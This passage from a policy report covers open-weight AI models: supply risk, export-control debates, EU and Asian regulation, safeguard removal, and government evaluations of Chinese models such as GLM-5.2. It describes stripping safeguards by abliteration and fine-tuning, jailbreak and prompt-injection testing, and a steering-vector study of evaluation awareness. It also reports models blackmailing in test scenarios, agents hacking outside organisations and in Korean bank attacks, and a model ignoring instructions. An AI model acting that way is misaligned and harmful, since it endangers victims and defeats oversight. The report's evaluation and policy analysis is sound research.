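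In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a sign of a potential shift in China's long embrace of open models. The shift is still only potential. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration duty continues until a revised catalogue takes effect. Adopting states should first check the final text's wording on automatic licences.

### American proposals to restrict open weights

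American export rules have so far not restricted published weights. On 13 January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US controls on exporting model weights. They covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that now appears in China's draft, but made a broad exception for public weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exception as a gap in American controls, and Just Security connects it with the backlash against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The Trump administration dropped the whole rule in May 2025.

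*China* (2026), a risk briefing by the consultancy AKE, reports that the release of Kimi K3 reopened the debate in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models as the US restricts advanced chips. The security case for restrictions rests largely on tests by CAISI. According to a summary CNAS (2026) published in August, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also argued that Chinese models were displacing American open-source developers, which is more a commercial complaint than a security one.

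Opponents doubt that such controls would work. Just Security expects limits on open-source models to be porous and favors basing the openness of each release on that model's risks. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

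The effect on an adopting state depends heavily on which country's models Washington restricts. A US ban on Chinese models would not stop a ministry in Nairobi from downloading Qwen. The ban could apply to American companies, including cloud providers and Hugging Face, but the ministry could still get the files from ModelScope, a model-sharing site that Alibaba runs. American companies would probably stop paying to host Chinese models, which might weaken their developers' reasons for publishing.

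A ban on releasing powerful American weights would do more damage to the supply, because it would remove the main alternative to Chinese models. Brookings says the greatest single potential threat to American AI leadership is policies that impede the country's open-weight providers. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. The debate was still unsettled in November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

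### Losing a model and losing its successors

A state that keeps copies of a model on its own servers is at almost no risk of losing it, though its own parliament could still ban it. Some licences, including Llama's, end if the user breaks their terms, but a government can avoid doing so.

The serious risk is that no better model follows. Suppose that a ministry holds the best open-weight model available today and never gets another. Epoch AI's figures put that model about 8 points behind the frontier on its index, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. After t months, the gap is

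**8 + 14 × t/12**

The difference in the length of task that each model can complete grows faster. If open models start L months behind and this length doubles every d months, the frontier model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

**2^((L + t)/d)**

For general work, Mozilla's estimates give L = 4.4 and d = 5.5. For cyber tasks, the middle of AISI's range gives L = 5.5, and its doubling time is 4.7 months. If the best closed model can now complete a 12-hour task and the ministry's model a seven-hour one, the table shows what happens at a steady pace:

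| Months without a new model | Gap on Epoch AI's index | Longest task, frontier | Longest task, frozen model | Frontier's advantage in cyber tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 points | 12 hours | 7 hours | 2 times |
| 6 | 15 points | 26 hours | 7 hours | 5 times |
| 12 | 22 points | 54 hours | 7 hours | 13 times |
| 24 | 36 points | 247 hours | 7 hours | 78 times |

The gap after one year is 22 points, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Only 14 of the 22 points come from the loss of supply, because the ministry would have been 8 points behind anyway. The last row is much less certain than the others, since nobody knows whether the current pace will last for two years.

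The frozen model will translate a form in 2028 as well as it does now, and the ministry can improve it with fine-tuning, better software and access to recent documents. A tax office might not notice the cutoff for years, but a cyber agency would notice within months because attackers would be using newer models. The agency probably couldn't make up for a thirteenfold difference by giving its model more time or more attempts.

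A frozen model also weakens the state's bargaining position. Holding the weights protects the country from a sudden cutoff, but that protection declines each year as the model ages. In the earlier example of a closed model worth $10 billion a year, if the open model's share of that value fell from 80% to 60%, the most a foreign supplier could demand would double from $2 billion to $4 billion a year.

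Supply can also slow down without stopping. If a model is L₀ months behind when it comes out and the next arrives T months later, the average lag is

**L₀ + T/2**

If Moonshot loses its overseas computing power, its users might wait a year for its next model instead of six months. For a model that starts two months behind the frontier, the longer wait would raise the average lag from five months to eight. Releases from other developers would shorten the wait, unless the same chip rules delayed them too.

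### Other suppliers

If all Chinese releases stopped, the best new open models would come from the United States. Raschka's measure put Amazon's Ergo 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 December, or about 3 points at Epoch AI's pace. The loss would be modest as long as American companies kept publishing.

Companies publish open-weight models for different reasons. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, with reasoning close to that of o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. State of AI places them a tier below the frontier. OpenAI earns its money from closed models, so it is unlikely to publish anything that would take many of those customers away. The same is true of Google, which publishes the small, useful Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Both companies are reasonable suppliers for translation and office work, but unreliable ones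 for anyone who needs a model near the frontier.

Nvidia has a stronger reason to publish capable models, because it sells more chips no matter who runs the models. Its Nemotron models are therefore probably the most dependable of the American families. But Nvidia's biggest customers include companies that sell closed models, and it may not want to compete too hard with them.

Reflection AI presents itself as an American open frontier lab. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, with Nvidia and Eric Schmidt among its backers. State of AI treats Reflection's first releases as a test of whether investors can sustain such a company. Reflection's AI governance lead made the case for domestic open models in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), citing a figure that three providers handle about 88% of American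 companies' AI use through APIs. That concentration is a problem, but Reflection would profit if companies adopted domestic open models. Its investors will also want a return, and the company could sell its best model instead of publishing it.

Mistral is the main commercial supplier of open-weight models outside the United States and China. Several governments have built on its models, though most other developers have switched to other models. Mistral has kept some of its models closed, including Mistral Medium 3. Its chief advantage for a European government is that neither the US nor the Chinese government licenses its releases.

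Having suppliers in more than one country protects supply better than adding suppliers in the same country. If five Chinese developers each independently had a 20% chance of choosing to end open releases within a year, the chance that all five would stop would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there were also a 10% chance that China's commerce ministry would bar them all from releasing models, the risk of losing all five would be about 10%. A sixth Chinese supplier would hardly change that, but a supplier in another country with its own independent 10% risk would reduce the risk of losing every supplier to about 1%. These probabilities are invented, and real risks are less independent, since one alarming advance in models' hacking ability could lead both Washington and Beijing to restrict releases in the same month.

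Publicly funded models don't depend on commercial motives. Switzerland can keep publishing Apertus even if the model earns nothing, and others can use its open data and code to continue the work. A parliament can still cut the budget, though, and Apertus is far behind the frontier. South Korea's national models are closer to it, but the country has few chips and designed its programme for its own industry.

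A pooled project could do better, and it could be useful as insurance without matching the frontier. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, a model one year behind needs about a third of the leader's training compute, and a model two years behind needs an eighth. But at the pace in the table, the first could complete tasks less than a quarter as long as the frontier model can, and the second about a twentieth as long. The model two years behind would keep public services running after a cutoff but would be of little use to a cyber agency. Leicht's $500 billion estimate is for a project that tries to reach the frontier. States that only want to replace a lost supply of open models should be able to spend much less.

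## What states can regulate once weights are public

A state without a frontier developer can still regulate the companies on its territory that host, run, modify or use a foreign open-weight model. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and its rules have little effect on criminals or on users abroad.

### From upload to use

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, presents as a model for agents, shows how many companies can stand between a developer and a user. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on K2.5 only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot then said, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor was using K2.5 through Fireworks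 AI, a cloud company, under a commercial agreement. A state can make rules for each kind of company in this chain:

| Point of regulation | Example | What a rule can require | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub that hosts the file | Hugging Face | Removal of particular files | Existing copies and hubs abroad |
| Cloud that runs the model | Fireworks AI | Identity checks, records or filters | Users with their own hardware or a foreign host |
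| Firm that modifies it | Cursor | Documentation and new tests | Anonymous modifiers |
| Firm that deploys it | A bank with a chatbot | Labels, human oversight, compensation for harm | Firms abroad, and models whose origin nobody discloses |
| Public buyer | A ministry | Conditions in contracts | Firms that don't sell to the state |

The cloud is a promising place to regulate the largest models. Most users of a model as big as Kimi K3 rent the hardware, and the cloud company knows who its customers are. But smaller models run on a desktop graphics card, with no cloud company involved.

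Governments can set conditions on what they buy without passing a new law. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that EU agencies were testing these models on secure infrastructure in October. Purchasing conditions can also apply to private firms. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC, in a story reposted by Slashdot, that Washington could bar federal agencies and the companies that serve them from using Chinese models.

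It is harder to check what private firms use. In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, and later obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. In their November report, the committees concluded that much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Composer 2 is a mild example, since its users worked out where it came from within days.

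### What the EU requires of developers

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. If a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer, not the hub, is the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

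A provider must normally:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

An open-source model is exempt from the first three duties if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and its provider offers it free of charge and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires large users to negotiate a separate agreement. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require such agreements.

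K2.5's licence is a borderline case for exemption. Like K2's, it requires high-revenue products to credit Kimi, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users. K2.5 probably qualifies, because large companies have to display Kimi's name but don't need permission to use the model. A model available only through its developer's paid service does not qualify, so Kimi K3 could not have been exempt during its first eleven days, when that was the only way to use it.

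The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI puts K2.5 below that threshold, at 5.8 × 10²⁴. K3 is probably above it. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) reaches 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion tokens of training. Epoch AI's figure for K2.5 implies that Moonshot trained that model on about 29 trillion tokens.

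The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider must also protect the model from theft, although this has little benefit once anyone can download the weights.

Compute is an imperfect measure of risk, especially for followers. When a developer distils a model from a stronger one, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so the distilled model can be more capable than its compute total suggests. The Commission can still designate a model below 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

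A developer can also avoid EU regulation by clearly excluding the European market. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to document a training process it never saw, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For K2.5 the threshold is

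**5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations**

K2.5 has 32.86 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a large amount for one ministry or company, therefore takes about

**6 × 32.86 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations**

This is about one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The costs in the next table assume that Nvidia H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at half their peak speed, which the Commission also assumes in its examples. Real fine-tuning is often less efficient.

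| Modification of K2.5 | Operations | Share of threshold | Chip rental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | $2 |
| 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% | $220 |
| 4 billion tokens (as in DeepSeek's R1 distillation) | 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% | $890 |
| 9.8 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 100% | $2.2 million |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 900% | – |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,700% | – |

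If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold for a model like K2.5 drops to a third of 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning K2.5 on a billion tokens would use only 0.6% of the reduced threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is meant to leave most fine-tuning outside the rules.

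Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from K2.5, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. It put its own share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Under the Commission's test, Cursor would be the provider of both models in Europe. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it adds the original model's compute to the modifier's. Composer 2 would therefore total about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations and count as a systemic risk, although K2.5 does not.

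A provider of this kind generally has to document only its own changes and new data, but if its model poses systemic risk, it must also meet the full safety duties. The one-third test therefore applies to a few well-funded companies that can comply.

The one-third threshold also misses the modification that matters most for misuse, which is removing safeguards. The House committees report that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. For K2.5, the same money would buy about 0.1% to 0.2% of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Abliteration, which edits the weights directly, needs almost no training. The Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk significantly however little computing it takes, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the provider rules cover supply "in the course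 of a commercial activity", and many people who post uncensored models are hobbyists using pseudonyms.

### Deploying firms and the Digital Omnibus

A European company that puts K2.5 into a customer chatbot has other duties, which apply to the finished product whether or not the model is open. Since 2 August 2026 the company has had to make sure that users know they are dealing with AI and that generated content carries a machine-readable mark. Companies had until 2 December to add the mark to products already on sale. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

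The stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were also due to take effect in August 2026. They include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It did not change the rules for model providers. This choice was unfortunate for adopting states, because the high-risk rules apply to companies on their own territory, while the provider rules depend largely on developers abroad.

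From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Regulators can use this ban to remove an app built on an open image model from the market, but it is much harder to enforce against someone who runs the same model at home.

### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that offer products or services using AI, as well as model developers. A Korean company with a chatbot built on K2.5 must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label the chatbot's output. If the company uses the model for a "high-impact" purpose, such as screening loan applicants, it must also manage the risks, keep records and have people supervise the system.

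The Act's safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10²⁶ training operations, about 17 times as many as K2.5 used. Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in Korea, but the thresholds are based on revenue and users, so a small developer whose weights Koreans merely download could fall below them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), roughly a month's rent for the hardware for Kimi K3. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, the Act's main effect is that law-abiding companies know what the government expects.

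Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no fines. It requires companies that use AI to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate and give advice when AI has harmed people's rights. A Japanese company that deploys K2.5 has to worry more about existing privacy, copyright and consumer protection laws.

Britain has relied on existing regulators instead of a general AI law. The Information Commissioner oversees a chatbot's use of personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority oversees a bank's use of AI, and the medicines regulator oversees diagnostic software. In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel expected an AI bill that year, probably mirroring parts of the EU's Act, but the government did not introduce one in 2025.

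Suppose that a company in each place builds a public chatbot on an unmodified K2.5:

| | Duties of the deploying company | Duties of Moonshot | Maximum fine for the deploying company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Tell users, mark generated content | Copyright policy, training-data summary | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea | Tell users, label generated content | Local representative, if large enough | 30 million won |
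| Japan | Cooperate with the government, obey existing law | None specific to open weights | None under the AI Promotion Act |
| UK | Obey existing law | None specific to open weights | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law |

Britain has no AI act, but a British company that mishandles personal data with K2.5 risks a far larger fine than any in South Korea's AI Basic Act. A state can therefore have considerable power over deployment without an AI law, if its ordinary regulators understand the technology and check how firms use it.

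### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model, order the provider to change or recall it, and impose fines up to the same maximum as for deploying companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

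The first test of these powers concerns closed models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Both companies sell services in Europe, so they have a reason to cooperate. A developer that only gives weights away has fewer European sales to lose and could not fully recall its model.

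The main Chinese model developers have also stayed out of the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to the Internet Law Review. About 190 organisations had signed it by early August, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. National authorities are responsible for most companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Many of these authorities are not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told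 the Commission which office would be their contact point, 第一财经 reported.

### The attacks on Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to break into South Korean banks and other financial companies. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 14 October the attacks had affected 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records. The security company CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker combined ARTEX, an automated hacking tool developed in China, with the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3.

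South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force for eight months. It could require a bank to label its chatbot and some foreign AI companies to appoint local representatives, but neither requirement would stop an attacker, who might be in another country. Hacking was already a crime, but the police still had to identify the attacker.

The regulator could act only on the victims and similar firms. It found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by 8 October and planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable. The authorities also considered relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that banks could defend themselves with AI. These measures could help whichever model the next attacker uses, so strengthening likely targets is probably the most useful thing a state can do about misuse of weights that are already public.

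The case is weaker evidence for restricting open weights than it first appears, because the attacker also used Grok 4.6, a closed model, and ran the models through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Companies' control over closed services did not prevent the attacks.

### How well built-in safeguards survive

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, it would matter much less that states can't control users. The usual safeguard is training a model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a modest amount of further training can undo it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point to thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards users have deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

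Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al.) cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning made models less safe, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could end up with one that gives dangerous advice more readily. A duty to retest after fine-tuning would help here, because the hospital doesn't want to misuse the model. Under the EU's one-third threshold, the provider rules will almost never require retesting.

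Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to protect a model for longer than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

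Under the Commission's assumptions, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes only about seven hours on one H100. The result is therefore encouraging about hobbyists but offers less reassurance about a well-funded group, which would still have to collect the missing text. Filtering is also harder for hacking than for biology, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

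To test what could happen if its safeguards failed, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it. OpenAI concluded that even this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. A regulator that wants to know what a release makes possible should ask for tests of this kind, which must be done before the weights are published.

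### Whether a ban could work

Supporters of restrictions argue that waiting makes the problem more expensive to fix. The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees point out that replacing AI models can also take months. They also object that anyone can now download models with strong hacking capabilities.

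Opponents reply that a ban would take useful tools away from people who obey the law. Hugging Face's staff, for example, relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. Kyle Chan thinks an outright ban on China's open models is ultimately impossible.

The answer depends on what exactly the state bans:

- **Publication.** A state can stop developers on its own territory from releasing weights, because there are few of them and they are easy to find. For a state with no such developer, this ban achieves nothing.
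- **Hosting.** A state can order local hubs and clouds to drop a model. That would end most casual use of the largest models, though users could still turn to hosts abroad.
- **Commercial use.** Large firms would mostly comply, because auditors, insurers and employees can expose them. Renamed models would get through, and so would foreign services that don't disclose which model they use.
- **Possession.** A state would have to search private computers. This can make sense for a narrow class of models that have no lawful use. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. But such an offence helps mainly to punish people whom the police already suspect, and extending it to general-purpose models would make criminals of ordinary programmers.

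A ban on hosting and commercial use could be enough to avoid dependence on a foreign supplier, because that dependence is determined by what most firms do. It would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, since one group with one copy could be enough to cause it. Licence terms have the same weakness. Meta's licence prohibited military use of Llama, but researchers linked to China's military reportedly used it anyway.

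Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, with stricter release conditions for more capable models and some weights possibly available only to verified users. This is more practical than a ban on possession because it applies before copies spread. But it works only if developers' home states adopt it, and one developer publishing an equally capable model elsewhere would defeat it.

Adopting states would therefore need an agreement with Washington and Beijing. The EU supports an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition.

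## What state evaluators learn from models they can download

A state can test a model whose weights are public without an agreement with Washington, Beijing or the developer. If the model is closed, what the state's evaluators can learn depends mostly on what the developer allows.

### What access to a closed model depends on

CAISI, the American evaluator, cannot force a company to hand over a model. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present role in 2025, it told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers, SSTI reported. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying of AI, "We're not going to regulate it." The EU's AI Office has had legal powers to test models since August 2026, but most other evaluators rely on developers' goodwill.

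The version of a closed model on general sale is often the wrong one to test, because developers add filters that block many of the requests an evaluator would use to measure hacking skill. An institute with an ordinary customer account therefore measures the model and its filters together. In its summer 2026 tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters switched off, which requires the developers' cooperation. Mythos Preview was not on general sale.

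The developer also decides how long evaluators have before a release, whether they see the model's full reasoning and what they may publish. It can leave a government out, as Singapore found with Mythos.

Early access lets evaluators report problems while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Evaluators of open-weight models usually get them only when the public does. Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, too late for anyone to recall the weights.

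### What the weights add

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 accelerators. Z.ai had no control over the tests and could not see the questions. This is important for private benchmarks because an evaluator who sends secret questions to a developer's API gives the developer a copy. When CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, they could run only some of their cyber tests.

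A downloaded model stays the same, whereas the developer of a closed model can change the model or its filters between two tests. An institute can therefore rerun an old test years later, or let another institute check the result on identical weights.

Weights also let researchers look inside the model and alter it. AISI's Model Transparency Team used GLM-5, an earlier model in the family, to repeat experiments by Anthropic on "evaluation awareness", according to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it. To find out, researchers edit the model's internal numbers h as in abliteration, but add a direction v instead of removing one:

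**h′ = h + βv**

Evaluators choose a steering vector, v, to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, with β setting the strength, and then check whether the model behaves worse. In AISI's experiment, the bad behaviour was blackmail in a test scenario. The team also tried control vectors unrelated to testing, including one derived from pairs of texts about where a book was placed, and these changed the rate of blackmail just as much. Worse behaviour after steering therefore doesn't prove that the model had behaved well because it noticed the test.

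Evaluators can also fine-tune a downloaded model to see what a malicious user could turn it into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. They can publish what they find, as can private companies and competitors. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the same model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells a competing product, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the results.

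### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and willingness to help with harmful requests. These are some of the ability scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building browser attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
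| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

All five models get nearly everything right in the last two rows, so those results hardly separate them. PortBench, whose tasks are private, separates them well. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

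To combine its benchmarks, CAISI uses a simpler version of Epoch AI's method, in which every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − D)/400))**

where C is the model's capability and D the task's difficulty. In May, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

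By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry, so that the agent works for the attacker. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models.

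A hacker could get GLM-5.2's help by leaving out any malicious motive. When CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, it refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured only whether it answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the result cannot show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon. That would take a study of "uplift", the extra success that people have with a model's help. CAISI (now called CAISSI in its parent agency's publications)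 released draft guidance on such studies in November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

CAISI also did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although it had the weights and could have done so. This is the assessment's most serious gap, because anyone can strip the refusals from downloaded weights, and a government worried about biological weapons needs to know what the model can do without them. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

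### The DeepSeek evaluations and national policy

CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

| | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
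| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | About 8 months behind | About 6 months behind |
| Cost | A similar US model cost 35% less on average | Cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | – |
| Hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey the attacker | – | No public attack worked |
| Malicious requests with a jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94%, US models with 8% | – | Refused most hacking requests |

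The September report also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

For a buyer, the most useful result of the May evaluation was the difference between DeepSeek's own test results and CAISI's. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 Pro matched models that were about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on GPQA Diamond, which is public (90% to 96%). It trailed by more than 30 points on two tests that developers could not easily train for, PortBench (44% to 78%) and the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 (46% to 79%).

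Critics can fairly say that these evaluations serve national policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" in them. ETCentric reported that CAISI's mandate also includes ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick presented the September results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones.

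But policy seems to have affected CAISI's choice of questions and its press release more than its measurements. CAISI reported in May that a Chinese model was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, the opposite of what it had found in September, and in July that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. British results on GLM-5.2's hacking skill agree with CAISI's. A state adopting these models can reasonably use CAISI's numbers, but it will have to test for itself how well they handle the state's language and whether American models are also slanted.

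### Japan's test of GLM-5.3

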